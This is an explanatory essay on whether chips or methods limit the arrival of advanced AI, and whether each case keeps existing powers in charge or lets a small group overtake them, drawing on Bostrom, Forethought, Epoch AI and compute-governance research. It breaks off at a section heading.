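# Whether hardware or software limits the arrival of advanced AI, and what that means for existing powers

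## What it means for hardware or software to limit the arrival of advanced AI

Artificial intelligence systems depend on hardware and software. Hardware means chips and the data centres and electricity that keep them running. Software, in the broad sense used here, means everything a developer has to know to turn those chips into a capable system. Forecasters have argued for decades about which of the two is in shorter supply for advanced AI, by which they usually mean systems that match or exceed humans at nearly all intellectual work.

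The argument was at first about when advanced AI would arrive. In *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, Shulman and Sandberg (2010) summarize the reasoning of earlier writers such as Hans Moravec and Ray Solomonoff. These writers expected processing power beyond that of the human brain to become cheap within several decades. The software for human-level AI would probably follow within another two decades, so human-level AI would probably exist before 2060. The second step assumes that hardware is the main obstacle.

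Philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) argues that the question also bears on power. Chips are expensive physical objects that rich firms can buy in bulk and governments can count or stop at a border, but a small team might have a decisive idea and tell nobody. The same technology could therefore leave power roughly where it is or move much of it to a small group, depending on which input was scarce when the technology arrived. This is an intuition, and almost every part of it is open to dispute.

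### Compute, software progress and effective compute

Compute is the computing power that developers use to train, test or run AI. They measure it in operations (single additions or multiplications) or in numbers of chips. Training is the long calculation that sets a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Each use of the finished model takes additional compute. Experimental compute is what developers use to try out research ideas before committing to a full training run.

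Software here means much more than program code. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, uses the term for "basically everything other than raw computer hardware" in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). This includes the structure of the model, the algorithm that trains it, ways of getting good data, and the programs around a model that let it use tools. Software progress means that reaching a given capability takes less compute over time.

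Researchers often combine the two inputs into a single quantity called effective compute. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in the field, describes it as training compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency. Suppose a developer trains a model on 1,000 chips for three months. A year later, it has 2,000 chips and methods that reach the same capability with a third of the compute. Another three-month run would then have two times three, or six times, the effective compute of the first. Matching it with the old methods would take 6,000 chips over the same period.

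This simplification is useful, but it assumes that a better method brings the same gain at every scale, which isn't true of some methods. Epoch AI discusses an experiment that compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design, the LSTM. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10<sup>15</sup> operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10<sup>16</sup>, so its advantage grew about fourfold when compute grew thirtyfold. These runs were tiny by commercial standards, and the exact factors may not apply to larger ones. But if the pattern holds, a developer who is short of chips also misses part of the benefit of better methods.

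Distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, causes a different problem. In a case that Epoch AI cites, a small language model called DistilBERT kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the compute. This apparent thirtyfold gain in efficiency excludes the compute used to train the teacher. Distillation can help a developer follow a leader with little compute, but a developer whose best model took 10<sup>25</sup> operations cannot use it to get beyond that model.

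Effective compute also leaves out how secure a developer's position is, which matters for questions about power. Suppose two developers have equal effective compute, but one has six times as many chips and the other has methods that are six times as efficient. Their models may be equally good, but the developer with more chips has the more secure position. Software and knowledge of algorithms are what Bostrom calls non-rival goods, meaning that one person's use of them leaves just as much for everyone else. A competitor that learns the better methods gets the whole sixfold gain at once, whereas one that wants to match the chips has to buy them.

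### Which input is scarce, and when

In a hardware-constrained transition, a shortage of compute is the main obstacle to advanced AI, and developers either know the methods they need or could easily find them. In a software-constrained transition, developers have enough compute but lack the methods. One way to tell the two apart is to imagine that every leading developer suddenly had ten times as many chips but no new ideas. Hardware was the constraint if advanced AI soon followed, and software was the constraint if developers only got faster or larger versions of systems that still lacked something essential.

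Whether hardware or software is the limit affects how much spare compute exists when advanced AI arrives. Sandberg (2010), in *Why early singularities are softer*, reasoned that if hardware is the limit, the first human-level AI will need nearly all the compute any project can afford, leaving little for more copies. If software is the limit, chips keep improving and accumulating while researchers look for the missing idea, and by the time they find it the world has far more compute than the first system needs. This surplus is called a hardware overhang. Its owners can use it to run many copies or, as Salamon (2011) pointed out, to run a system at far more than human speed. In a hypothetical example where one copy needs 10,000 chips, a world with 20,000 suitable chips can run two copies, and a world with 20 million can run 2,000.

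Few chips are idle at present, but chips that are busy answering customers' requests are still part of an overhang if their owner can switch them to the new system. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimated that the world's capacity for running models of a given size grows about 3.4 times a year, while rough proxies for demand grow about tenfold. Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch—and how will it affect chatbots?* describes the rationing that users have already faced, such as Anthropic's decision to make subscribers use up their limits faster at peak hours. This shortage of compute for running existing models is weak evidence about whether more chips would bring advanced AI sooner, since the world could be short of chips for everyday work and still have plenty for a system that nobody has invented yet.

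The limiting input can also change over time. In 2010 Sandberg leaned towards software as the limit, because hardware capacity had grown a billionfold since 1970 and the number of people in computer science twentyfold, without an equally radical improvement in machine intelligence. He suspected that the important inventions had to come one after another, so that 10,000 people working for a year probably could not beat 1,000 people working for ten. Later experience suggests that hardware can be the limit too. Forethought describes GPT-3 as basically a scaled-up GPT-2, yet the extra compute took it from babble to coherent dialogue and working computer code. A missing idea may be the limit until someone finds it, and chips may then be the limit until scaling up that idea brings little further improvement. Developers are currently acting as though compute will continue to matter. *International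 AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that they have announced hundreds of billions of dollars of investment in data centres.

A shortage of chips is always relative to some method of building advanced AI. Suppose known methods would work with a thousand times today's compute. Developers could wait for the chips or look for a method a thousand times as efficient. Whether to call AI hardware-constrained in this case depends on how hard such a method is to find. If someone unexpectedly found a method a million times as efficient, the shortage would become a large overhang, with far more compute available than advanced AI requires, even if no new chips were made.

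A shortage of chips can also look like a shortage of ideas. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations work at small scale but fail at large scale. A researcher without the compute for large tests may have many ideas but can't tell which are good. How much this matters depends on what economists call the elasticity of substitution, which is how easily one input can replace another. It is high if extra researchers can make up for missing chips by designing cleverer experiments that need less compute, and low if they mostly end up waiting for results.

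Data and energy could also be limits, besides chips and methods. Bengio and colleagues name both as bottlenecks that could slow progress before 2030. Energy belongs with hardware here, since chips need power to run. Data is harder to classify. Epoch AI counts better data as software progress, but a data set that a firm keeps to itself is in some ways more like a stock of chips. Bostrom thought data was harder to assess than computing power, because the answer depends on which kind of data turns out to be critical, and in 2017 many important data sets were private while many others were public.

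### Why a software constraint is different from a software explosion

A "software intelligence explosion" is closer to the opposite of a software-constrained transition than to an extreme case of one. Under a software constraint, chips are plentiful but methods are missing, whereas in a software intelligence explosion, methods improve faster and faster while the stock of chips stays fixed.

Forethought's version starts from AI that can do all the work of AI research. These systems improve AI software, which makes them more capable or lets the same chips run more of them, and they then improve the software again. Because this loop runs through software alone, it avoids a common objection to an intelligence explosion, that better chips take a long time to design and manufacture. Forethought holds hardware constant to study the loop by itself, but grants that in reality the supply of chips would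 probably keep growing.

Whether the loop speeds up depends on the returns to software research, *r*, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If efficiency doubles, *r* is 1, and if it quadruples, *r* is 2. In the model used in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, progress accelerates if and only if *r* is above 1.

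A simplified case shows why. Let *R* be cumulative research and *S* be software efficiency, and suppose *S* is proportional to *R<sup>r</sup>*. Suppose also that AI does all the research, and that the amount it does each month is proportional to *S*, because more efficient software lets the same chips run more automated researchers.

- With *r* = 2, a doubling of *R* makes the automated workforce four times as large. The next doubling of *R* takes twice as much research as the last one, so it takes half the time.
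- With *r* = 0.5, the workforce grows only about 1.4 times. The next doubling takes about 1.4 times as long as the last, and progress slows down.

This leaves out experimental compute, which a larger workforce would have to share. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues there is a good chance that a shortage of compute would not slow an explosion until its late stages, but this is one of the most disputed points in the subject.

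A software constraint can lead to a software explosion. Chips pile up for years until someone finds the missing method, and the resulting AI takes over AI research and quickly improves software on chips that already exist. But either can happen without the other. An explosion could follow a hardware-constrained arrival if systems able to do research appeared as soon as there were enough chips and began improving their own software. After a software-constrained arrival with *r* below 1, the owners of the overhang would run thousands of copies, causing a burst of activity followed by a slowdown.

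The claim that software limits advanced AI could favour either a newcomer with an idea or an incumbent with a data centre, depending on which of the two conditions is meant. Before the missing method is found, the advantage lies with whoever has the idea, and that might be a small group. Once AI is doing the research, much depends on how many automated researchers each group can run, which in turn depends on chips. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) therefore predicts that the owners of existing AI chips and algorithms would control a software explosion.

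### Who counts as an existing power

Bostrom uses "status quo powers" to mean those who hold wealth and political power before advanced AI arrives. The term covers today's governments and elites but also ordinary people, each in proportion to the money and political influence they already have. So if status quo powers keep their influence, a billionaire and a subsistence farmer will have shares of the future as unequal as the ones they have now.

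Firms are harder to classify, and Bostrom puts them on both sides. He contrasts the status quo with whichever company or laboratory turns out to do well at AI, but he also lists large corporations, alongside national projects, as developers that status quo powers are more likely to control. Perhaps the best way to reconcile these is to classify firms by the source of their influence. A company that was already rich and buys its way into AI is then a status quo power, while one that becomes powerful through a discovery is a newcomer. An established technology giant with a leading AI lab is a mix of the two.

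Existing powers would not necessarily all fare alike, either. Governments can tax and regulate, and in an emergency they can seize data centres, but only those within their reach. Forethought notes that most AI compute is in the United States, so the American government might gain influence while most other governments lost it. Wealthy people can buy compute or shares in the firms that own it. Ordinary citizens have less money to spend on either, and much of their influence comes from their votes and from others needing their work. Advanced AI could reduce that need while leaving every property right intact. The claim that "existing powers" keep control could therefore hold for a few states and firms but not for most people.

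### The 2017 claim and four positions on it

Bostrom made his claim in a few paragraphs of a paper about openness, meaning the prompt public release of AI code, algorithms and research findings. He argued that openness might give status quo powers more influence over the world after advanced AI if hardware is the bottleneck, and less if software is. He did not know which it would be, so he called the overall effect ambiguous.

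Bostrom's conclusion compares a more open world with a more closed one under the same bottleneck. People often take from it a simpler claim, that a hardware limit favours incumbents and a software limit favours newcomers. That claim compares the two bottlenecks, regardless of what developers publish. The reasoning behind the two claims overlaps, but someone could accept either and reject the other. Openness in Bostrom's sense also differs from releasing an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, because a developer can publish the parameters and keep the methods behind them secret.

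Four positions have taken shape around these claims:

1. A hardware limit keeps existing powers in charge, because compute can be bought with wealth and governments have some ability to control it.
2. A software limit gives a small group the chance to overtake them, by finding one decisive idea when the chips to exploit it already exist.
3. Whoever owns the most chips wins under either limit, since even a brilliant new method needs machines to run on.
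4. Neither limit decides who holds power, which depends more on how well states and firms put AI to use once they have it.

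## The case that a hardware limit keeps existing powers in charge

If every developer can use the same algorithms, or even the same source code, Bostrom expected the main remaining differences between developers to be in access to computation and data. Openness is one way to reach that situation. A hardware limit comes close to it even if nobody publishes anything, because developers already know the methods or can easily find them, so people often apply Bostrom's argument directly to a hardware-constrained transition. The two situations still differ, because a secret method that trains models three times as efficiently would be worth having under a hardware limit, and openness would remove that advantage.

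### From shared algorithms to existing wealth

Compute is likely to end up with those who already have wealth and power. Bostrom described it as "fairly widely distributed", "quite fungible with wealth" and "somewhat possible for governments to control". Nobody therefore starts with a near-monopoly, but the rich have an advantage because money can be turned into compute. Governments have one too, even if they own few chips, because they can control compute to some extent.

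Bostrom contrasted this with algorithmic breakthroughs in a world where developers keep their work secret. He called access to these breakthroughs "lumpy, stochastic, and local", meaning that they come in large steps, partly by luck, and in one place. He thought a single corporation or small group was more likely to make a critical discovery than to get a similar advantage by controlling most of the world's compute. This seems plausible, because a group trying to corner the chip market would have to outbid everyone else for a long time, and governments would see this and might object.

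Suppose three countries have 50%, 30% and 20% of the world's wealth, and each spends the same fraction of it on chips. If they share all methods, they also have 50%, 30% and 20% of the effective compute. Now suppose the poorest country secretly finds a method that is ten times as efficient. Its 20 units of compute do the work of 200, while the other two countries have 80 between them, so it has 71% of the total without buying any more chips.

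The example assumes that the rich buy chips in proportion to their wealth, but they may not. A wealthy government that ignores AI gets no influence from compute it could have bought. Buyers may also have to wait for their chips. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) noted that even companies with multibillion-dollar budgets had to wait months or years for large orders. The wait would presumably be longer in a hardware-constrained transition, when everyone is short of chips. Influence would then match wealth only among those who ordered early, and a rich state that started buying a year before advanced AI arrived might be able to get very few chips.

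Data fits the argument less well, and Bostrom found its distribution harder to assess. He observed that many data sets are useful mainly for one application and that researchers can often find substitutes. If so, private data gives its owner only a small lead in building advanced AI. But if only one company collects the critical data, such as records of how customers use its models, a small group could control it, and sharing algorithms would not bring influence back into line with wealth.

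Publishing AI science and code would make compute, which governments can partly control, more important. But Bostrom thought this would also make it harder for a state to nationalize AI development, because more groups in more countries would be doing the work.

### Why chips are easier to govern than ideas

Bostrom mentioned governments' ability to control compute only briefly. Research on compute governance, which means using hardware to regulate AI, has since explained the reasons for it. Sastry and colleagues argue that compute is easier to govern than data, algorithms or talent because it is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and has a concentrated supply chain.

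Training a leading model is hard to hide because it takes tens of thousands of chips in large buildings with heavy power and cooling equipment. Sastry and colleagues calculate that a cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips draws more than 25 megawatts before counting networking, storage and cooling. They cite an estimate that only about 140 data centres above 100 megawatts existed in 2023. Satellite images can reveal most such sites, although an owner could hide one underground or inside another industrial facility. A government also can't learn what a data centre's chips are computing just by finding the site.

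Whoever has a chip can stop others from using it, if necessary by unplugging it, and computing power in use by one person isn't available to anyone else. Published algorithms are much harder to withhold because any number of people can use them at once. In the 1970s the American government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm.

Inspectors can count chips and measure their speed, memory and connections. A regulator can therefore set a limit measured in computing operations, and two states can compare their stocks of chips. Talent is much harder to measure, since citation counts and similar scores are poor guides to what a researcher will discover.

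When Sastry and colleagues wrote, a few companies dominated the supply chain for advanced AI chips. Nvidia had over 90% of the market for designing the graphics chips used in data centres. TSMC manufactured the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, and it depended on ASML, the only maker of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print very fine circuit patterns. Those machines took decades and billions of dollars to develop, so a country that loses access to them can't quickly replace them.

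Software progress weakens this kind of control, and better methods for training across many small sites would make large projects harder to spot. Sastry and colleagues reply that although a given capability requires less compute over time, the best models require more. As long as scaling keeps improving models, a few developers with very large amounts of compute will probably build the most capable systems, and governments can regulate those developers.

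This reply is strongest in a hardware-constrained transition, where the first advanced AI needs nearly all the compute a project can get. It is weaker a few years later, when others can build the same system with far fewer chips. Sastry and colleagues accept that controls on compute may mostly affect when others get a capability. If so, existing powers would have to use the delay to secure their position some other way.

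### The comparison with enriched uranium

Writers on compute governance often compare AI chips with nuclear material. In Sastry and colleagues' version, miners extract uranium ore, processors turn it into yellowcake powder, and enrichment plants turn the powder into fuel for power stations or material for bombs. In the AI supply chain, factories turn raw materials into chips, and developers use the chips to train models that fall below or above some level of capability. Both chains contain slow, expensive steps that a government could monitor.

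Governments already oversee the nuclear supply chain through export controls, serial numbers, remote monitoring and inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Sastry and colleagues think these measures deserve some of the credit for the slow spread of nuclear weapons. Chips may even be easier to control in one respect, because some steps in making advanced chips have only one manufacturer. By comparison, the goods with both civilian and military uses covered by the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which coordinates export controls among states, each have between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

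*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes treating advanced AI chips as governments treat enriched uranium, and likens the effect of compute on AI capabilities to the effect of fissile material on a weapon's yield. Sastry and colleagues point out that chips do the processing, so a chip is more like a centrifuge and a data centre is more like an enrichment plant. The centrifuge seems the better match, and it makes smuggling look worse, because a smuggled chip can help to train one model after another, whereas a bomb uses up its uranium.

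The comparison fails in several ways that matter for control:

- **Chips aren't radioactive.** As *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes, border officials can physically detect nuclear material, but have no equivalent way to detect chips.
- **Forbidden computation leaves no physical trace.** Nuclear inspectors can measure how far a plant has enriched its uranium, which helps them tell civilian fuel from weapons material. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) points out that inspectors in a data centre would find nothing comparable. One proposed remedy is to build controls into the chips themselves, but this may take several years to develop and deploy.
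- **A trained model can be copied.** Knowing how to design a nuclear weapon isn't enough to make one, because the builder still needs the material. Someone who obtains the trained parameters of a model can skip the large training run altogether.
- **Nuclear institutions took decades to build.** They grew out of international crises, and North Korea still obtained weapons. AI might not leave governments that much time.

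The first two problems may be manageable. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes Baker's argument that checking compliance with AI agreements might be no harder than problems arms inspectors have already handled, if inspectors focus on chips and states develop the methods and institutions in advance.

Copying is a more serious problem for the claim that existing powers would stay in charge, because someone without the hardware to train an advanced model could still obtain one. A state could guard its chips well and still lose much of its advantage if one developer published a model's parameters or a spy stole them. The recipient would need far fewer chips to run a single copy of the model than to train it, though running it on a large scale would still require chips.

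### Which existing powers would keep their influence

Bostrom's argument depends on compute being widely spread, whereas the case for compute governance depends partly on its supply being concentrated. Both can be true, because many firms and countries can own or rent chips that very few companies know how to make. Sastry and colleagues describe control over computation as "fairly widely distributed", and add in a footnote that the supply chain for AI chips and large data centres is extremely concentrated.

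But the two facts favour different powers. If wide ownership matters more, influence goes to wealthy states, large firms and investors in many countries, roughly in proportion to what they can spend. If supply matters more, it goes to the few companies that everyone else depends on, and above all to the governments that can give those companies orders. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that export controls by the United States and its allies preserve the option of using a "chokehold on compute" to support an international AI agency.

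Wealth may be of little help to a government outside that alliance, because an export ban works by keeping chips from buyers who can afford them. This puts two of Bostrom's premises in tension, since compute can't be both fully exchangeable for wealth and fully under government control. The more control governments exert, the less closely influence will follow wealth. A rich country that makes no chips should want compute to be exchangeable for wealth, while a country that controls a key supplier should want it to be under government control.

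How much each fact matters probably depends on how long the transition takes. If it lasts a few months, installed chips will largely determine the outcome, and cutting off new supplies will have little time to work. If it lasts many years, a country without new chips will fall behind but also have time to build its own supply chain. Sastry and colleagues expect export controls to encourage such attempts, although they think success would be extremely hard.

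Concentrated supply also weakens Bostrom's premise that nobody is likely to corner the world's compute. A private group would still find this difficult, but a government with authority over a critical supplier might not, since it could keep the chips for itself and its allies. Such a government is already a status quo power, so the conclusion that existing powers stay in charge still holds. But it no longer follows that they would keep their influence in proportion to what they had before, because one or two states could gain enormously while the rest lost out. Sastry and colleagues warn that compute governance can be used to "prop up the powerful".

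### Whether this would be a good outcome

Bostrom wrote that people might favour a world in which hardware is the main source of AI power if they would rather see advanced AI controlled by status quo powers, in proportion to what those powers already have, than by a group that happened to succeed at AI. Openness would make that world more likely. The argument has force only for people who share that preference, and Bostrom did not claim that existing powers deserve to stay in charge.

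*Thoughts on AGI and world government* considers the possibility that the first project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) becomes something like a world government. It tentatively favours a project led by a state rather than a company, because nobody has designed or tested corporate governance for political power. A chief executive might outwit the board, collude with it or ignore it, and become a dictator in practice.

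But states can be dictatorships too. Our World in Data reports that the number of people with democratic rights fell from 3.9 billion in 2016 to 2.2 billion in 2025. India, with 1.4 billion people, accounts for most of that fall, so the total depends heavily on how researchers classify one country. Other figures also suggest that autocracy is widespread, however. According to Democracy Without Borders, the V-Dem Institute, which rates political systems around the world, estimates that 74% of people now live in autocracies and only 7% in liberal democracies. The V-Dem Institute's *Democracy Report 2026* (2026) also finds that American democracy has fallen back to its 1965 level. The American decline is especially important if influence comes from controlling the supply of chips, because the United States holds much of that control.

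Keeping power where it is would therefore mean something different now from what it meant when Bostrom wrote. Autocracies still might not get 74% of the influence, because his formula counts wealth and political power, and many rich countries are democracies. But the more the formula favours rich democracies, the stronger another objection becomes, because less influence is left for the world's poor, many of whom already have little say in their own governments.

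Bostrom has since addressed the position of the poor more directly in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), which proposes that companies develop AGI under government regulation and sell shares to people all over the world. He concedes that people in lower-income countries would each have very little influence, and that the richest 1% own almost half of global wealth. But he argues that the realistic alternatives are worse. A project owned by the American government, for example, would shut out the 95.8% of people who live outside the United States.

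He supports this with the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 when everyone has the same amount and approaches 1 when one person has everything. He estimates it at about 0.90 to 0.92 for global share ownership and 0.96 for an American project owned equally by all Americans and nobody else. The comparison is a reasonable argument against nationalization but a weak one for the existing distribution, since both numbers are close to the maximum. Share ownership may also overstate how widely control is spread. Bostrom notes that three asset managers control about a quarter of the votes in the large American companies that make up the S&P 500 index.

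Some readers objected to taking the existing distribution as a starting point. In a discussion of *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* on the forum LessWrong, one commenter argued that the plan would legitimize a huge windfall for founders and early investors who had, in the commenter's view, made human extinction more likely. Another felt that it didn't take seriously enough why people might dislike the status quo. Someone replied in defense of a presumption against confiscating what people had earned under existing rules, and suggested that governments could redistribute through taxes, for instance by adding 10 percentage points to the rate on incomes above $1 trillion. That would help only if governments could still tax people who had become so powerful.

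Part of the disagreement may arise because people prefer existing powers for two different reasons. One is that existing powers are more legitimate than an AI lab, though this is hard to argue for an autocracy. The other is that there are many of them, so no single group can impose its wishes on everyone. The second reason can appeal even to people who dislike most current governments, but it depends on compute staying widely spread, so it doesn't support a world in which one state controls the supply of chips.

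In a note to the 2017 paper, Bostrom gave a self-interested reason for people alive today to want benefits spread widely. A future civilization's resources could be so vast that a small fraction would give a person nearly everything they could use. Getting some share would then matter far more than getting a large one. A guaranteed billionth of those resources is the same on average as a 1% chance of a ten-millionth. But if a billionth provides a long and extremely comfortable life, the gamble adds little benefit and carries a 99% chance of getting nothing. People who want to be richer than their neighbours might still gamble, since no amount of total wealth can satisfy everyone who wants that.

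Bostrom used this reasoning to explain why people who prioritize those already alive might find a closer race to build AI more attractive. He judged differently for people who care mainly about reducing existential risk, because a close race makes it harder for the leader to pause for safety work. The reasoning also supports distributing influence more equally than in proportion to existing wealth. Under strict proportionality, a person with no money or political power before advanced AI gets nothing afterwards, unless a government or donor chooses to share.

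## The case that a software limit lets a small group overtake them

If advanced AI depends on a missing method, a rich state can hire thousands of researchers and still lose to a small group that happens to think of it first. But the discovery would change who holds power only if the group could use it on a large scale before bigger rivals reacted. Those who think this is possible usually argue that powerful chips would already be plentiful if the discovery came late.

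### Why a late arrival would be abrupt

Shulman and Sandberg examined the argument that cheap hardware will lead to human-level AI, which will lead to an intelligence explosion. In his summary of their talk, *Why early singularities are softer*, Sandberg accepts that computers as powerful as a brain will probably become cheap. He also finds it moderately plausible that human-level AI would cause an explosion, because developers could copy it and run it fast. Critics usually attack the step from cheap hardware to human-level AI, since people can own a powerful computer without knowing how to build an AI on it.

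To assess that step, the two looked at how much hardware improvements had advanced AI in the past. In many fields they found only a weak link. Faster machines had helped with chess, text processing and computer vision, and had let researchers use larger data sets, but better software often brought bigger improvements. This evidence predates today's language models, but a later finding is consistent with it. According to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary: Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thompson and colleagues found in 2022 that exponential improvements in hardware brought only linear gains. An industry that can afford exponential growth in compute might still make substantial progress through linear gains.

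Shulman and Sandberg concluded that advanced AI would arrive gradually if it came early and abruptly if it came late, because only a late arrival would come with a hardware overhang. An early AI would at first grow about as fast as hardware does. Sandberg thought it was hard to argue coherently that AI would arrive both late and smoothly.

Suppose running one human-level system would cost $10 million a year when hardware first becomes good enough, and compute per dollar doubles every two years. If researchers find the missing idea 20 years later, compute per dollar will have doubled ten times, and the same $10 million will pay for 1,024 copies. A delay of 10 years would give 32 copies, and 30 years about 33,000. So a group that could once have afforded only one automated worker would have the equivalent of a large organization as soon as it found the idea.

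An overhang could build up faster than this at the current rate of construction. *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (Newman, 2026) reports that the world's AI computing capacity doubles every seven months, which would multiply it a thousandfold in just under six years. But the world's total grows partly because firms spend more, so a small group's own budget wouldn't buy a thousand times as much computing. The group would have to rent most of the chips or find investors to pay for them.

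Sandberg worried that a sudden breakthrough after years of disappointment would catch most societies unprepared and give a strong advantage to whoever moved first. He suggested that brain emulation, which means scanning a brain in detail and simulating it on a computer, might avoid this. Emulation might produce human-level intelligence before anyone understood how to design it, and if it depended mainly on computing power, it might arrive while hardware was still scarce. But emulation also depends on neuroscience, and if researchers got stuck there, it would have a software limit of its own. The spare hardware could then run thousands of emulated brains as easily as thousands of AIs.

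### How the size of a group affects its chances

An overhang benefits whichever group finds the missing idea, large or small. Bostrom expected breakthroughs to come in large steps, partly by luck and in one place, and the history of AI looks somewhat like this. *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (Alexander, 2026) lists six landmarks on the way to modern language models, from neural networks in the 1950s to methods from 2024 that let a model reason at length before answering. Only one, modern deep learning, falls between 1967 and 2017. However, any list of landmarks will look uneven because it leaves out the small steps.

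*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence. The researchers started from an estimate that algorithms made training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. When they tested important innovations from that period in small models, those innovations accounted for less than a tenfold gain. MIT FutureTech, the group behind the research, attributes most of the decade's gains to innovations that help more as training compute grows. A few ideas may therefore matter much more than the rest, as Bostrom supposed, but a group with little compute might not see how good they are.

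Uneven progress doesn't by itself favour small groups. In a note to his 2017 paper, Bostrom illustrated this with a model he called "too simple to be realistic". In the model, building advanced AI takes *k* key ideas, and each researcher finds any given idea at an average rate of *a* per year. Someone who works alone for *y* years finds a given idea with probability *p* = 1 − e<sup>−*ay*</sup>, and all *k* ideas with probability *p<sup>k</sup>*. For a group of *n* people who share what they find, these probabilities are *q* = 1 − e<sup>−*any*</sup> and *q<sup>k</sup>*. The group is therefore (*q*/*p*)<sup>*k*</sup> times as likely to succeed as one person, a ratio that grows quickly with *k*.

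Suppose an idea takes 1,000 researcher-years to find on average, and everyone has one year to work. One person then has about a 0.1% chance of finding it (*p*), and a laboratory of 100 people has about a 9.5% chance (*q*). The table compares this laboratory with 100 people who each work alone.

| Situation | Chance that the laboratory succeeds | Chance that at least one loner succeeds | Laboratory's advantage |
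|---|---|---|---|
| Three ideas missing, all research secret | 0.086% | 0.00001% | About 8,600 times |
| Two ideas public, one missing | 9.5% | 9.5% | None |

The loners as a group are exactly as likely as the laboratory to find all three secret ideas, but they rarely succeed because one person almost never finds all three. Once two of the ideas are public, a person needs to find only the third, so 100 people working apart do as well as 100 working together. Publishing two ideas makes the laboratory about 110 times more likely to succeed, and the loners nearly a million times more likely.

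Any particular lone researcher still has only about a 0.1% chance of winning. But if one idea is missing, the chance that *some* lone researcher or small team wins equals their combined share of all researchers. If 10,000 people work in large laboratories and 30,000 work alone or in small teams, that chance is three in four.

### How openness changes the effect of each limit

These results give four cases, depending on whether research is open and which input is scarce.

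| | Hardware limit | Software limit |
|---|---|---|
| Closed research | Compute matters most, but a secret gain in efficiency could put a poorer group ahead | Favours large groups, which are likelier to find all the missing ideas themselves |
| Open research | Favours existing powers, because everyone has the same methods and results depend on compute | Gives small groups their best chance, because anyone can add the last idea to the public ones |

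Bostrom claims that opening up research strengthens existing powers if hardware is the limit and weakens them if software is, provided that large groups are more representative of existing powers than small ones. A software limit favours newcomers only when research is open. If research is closed and several ideas are missing, a software limit favours a national project or a large company over a "guy in a garage". Bostrom allowed an exception if the successful design turns out to be extremely simple.

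In 2017 Bostrom described most leading developers as highly open, but Newman reports that leading American laboratories now rarely publish their advances, although Chinese companies often do. Even one secret can give a laboratory a large advantage. Suppose the 100-person laboratory privately knows one idea that outsiders lack, and both it and the outsiders still need a second. The laboratory then has a 9.5% chance of finishing within the year, while the 100 loners together have about 0.01%, which makes the laboratory about 950 times as likely to succeed.

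In the open case, a small group that publishes its final insight as promptly as everyone else gives it to firms with far more chips. The group can win only if research stays open until the last step and the group then keeps its final insight secret. This is plausible, since Bostrom discussed projects that start open and close later.

The rise of ChatGPT was somewhat similar. Google invented the key technologies, as Newman recounts, but OpenAI surprised it by turning them into a product. OpenAI was much smaller than Google, though it had Microsoft's funding.

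### What the model leaves out

In Bostrom's model, researchers can find the ideas in any order, whereas Sandberg thought that important inventions mostly have to come one after another. If the three secret ideas must come in a fixed order, both sides become roughly six times less likely to succeed, but the laboratory's advantage rises only from about 8,600 times to 9,300.

The result depends much more on whether 100 colleagues have ideas 100 times as often as one person. They may all pursue the same leads, or a manager may rule out the unusual ones. Suppose they find ideas only ten times as often as one person, while the loners all try different things. The laboratory's advantage then falls to about tenfold when three ideas are missing. If only one is missing, the loners together have a 9.5% chance of finding it, against 1% for the laboratory.

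Researchers also differ in ability, but even a lone inventor ten times as productive as everyone else would be only about 1/875 as likely as the laboratory to find three secret ideas. Changing jobs might help more. Bostrom noted that ideas spread when staff move, and a researcher who leaves a secretive laboratory knowing two of the ideas needs to find only the third.

The most important omission is probably the compute needed to test ideas. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 36 innovations used in the open-weight models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimated the compute used to develop each. About half could have been developed with only eight Nvidia H100 chips, or with no more computing operations than training GPT-2 took. The inventors of the transformer trained every model in their paper on one machine with eight older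 chips. So a small group could have made at least one of the field's most important discoveries with equipment that many universities could afford.

Such discoveries are getting more expensive. Barnett found that the number of operations used to develop each innovation grew by a factor of about 2.5 a year, excluding innovations that needed almost no computation. The computing power a dollar could buy grew by a factor of only about 1.3 a year, so the cost of the experiments nearly doubled annually. If the trends continue, half of new innovations will need more than about 1,000 H100s by 2028. Some ideas need many chips even though they take little computation. ZeRO, a way of splitting a model's training across processors, was developed using hardware equivalent to about 50 H100s.

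Barnett counted only the experiments reported in the papers introducing each innovation. Including failed attempts and later tests at larger scale would raise the compute totals, perhaps by a lot. But researchers with fewer chips might have used them more carefully, so the figures don't show the least compute each innovation needed.

People sometimes cite DeepSeek as an example of what better methods can do for a developer with limited hardware. Epoch AI notes that the final training run for DeepSeek-V3 took 2.8 million chip-hours, compared with about 31 million on more powerful chips for Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model. But 2.8 million chip-hours is still 1,000 chips running for almost four months, and DeepSeek's most useful innovations work best at scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* observes that many past improvements also worked best at scale, so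 a small group would miss part of their benefit.

### Whether there would be any spare chips

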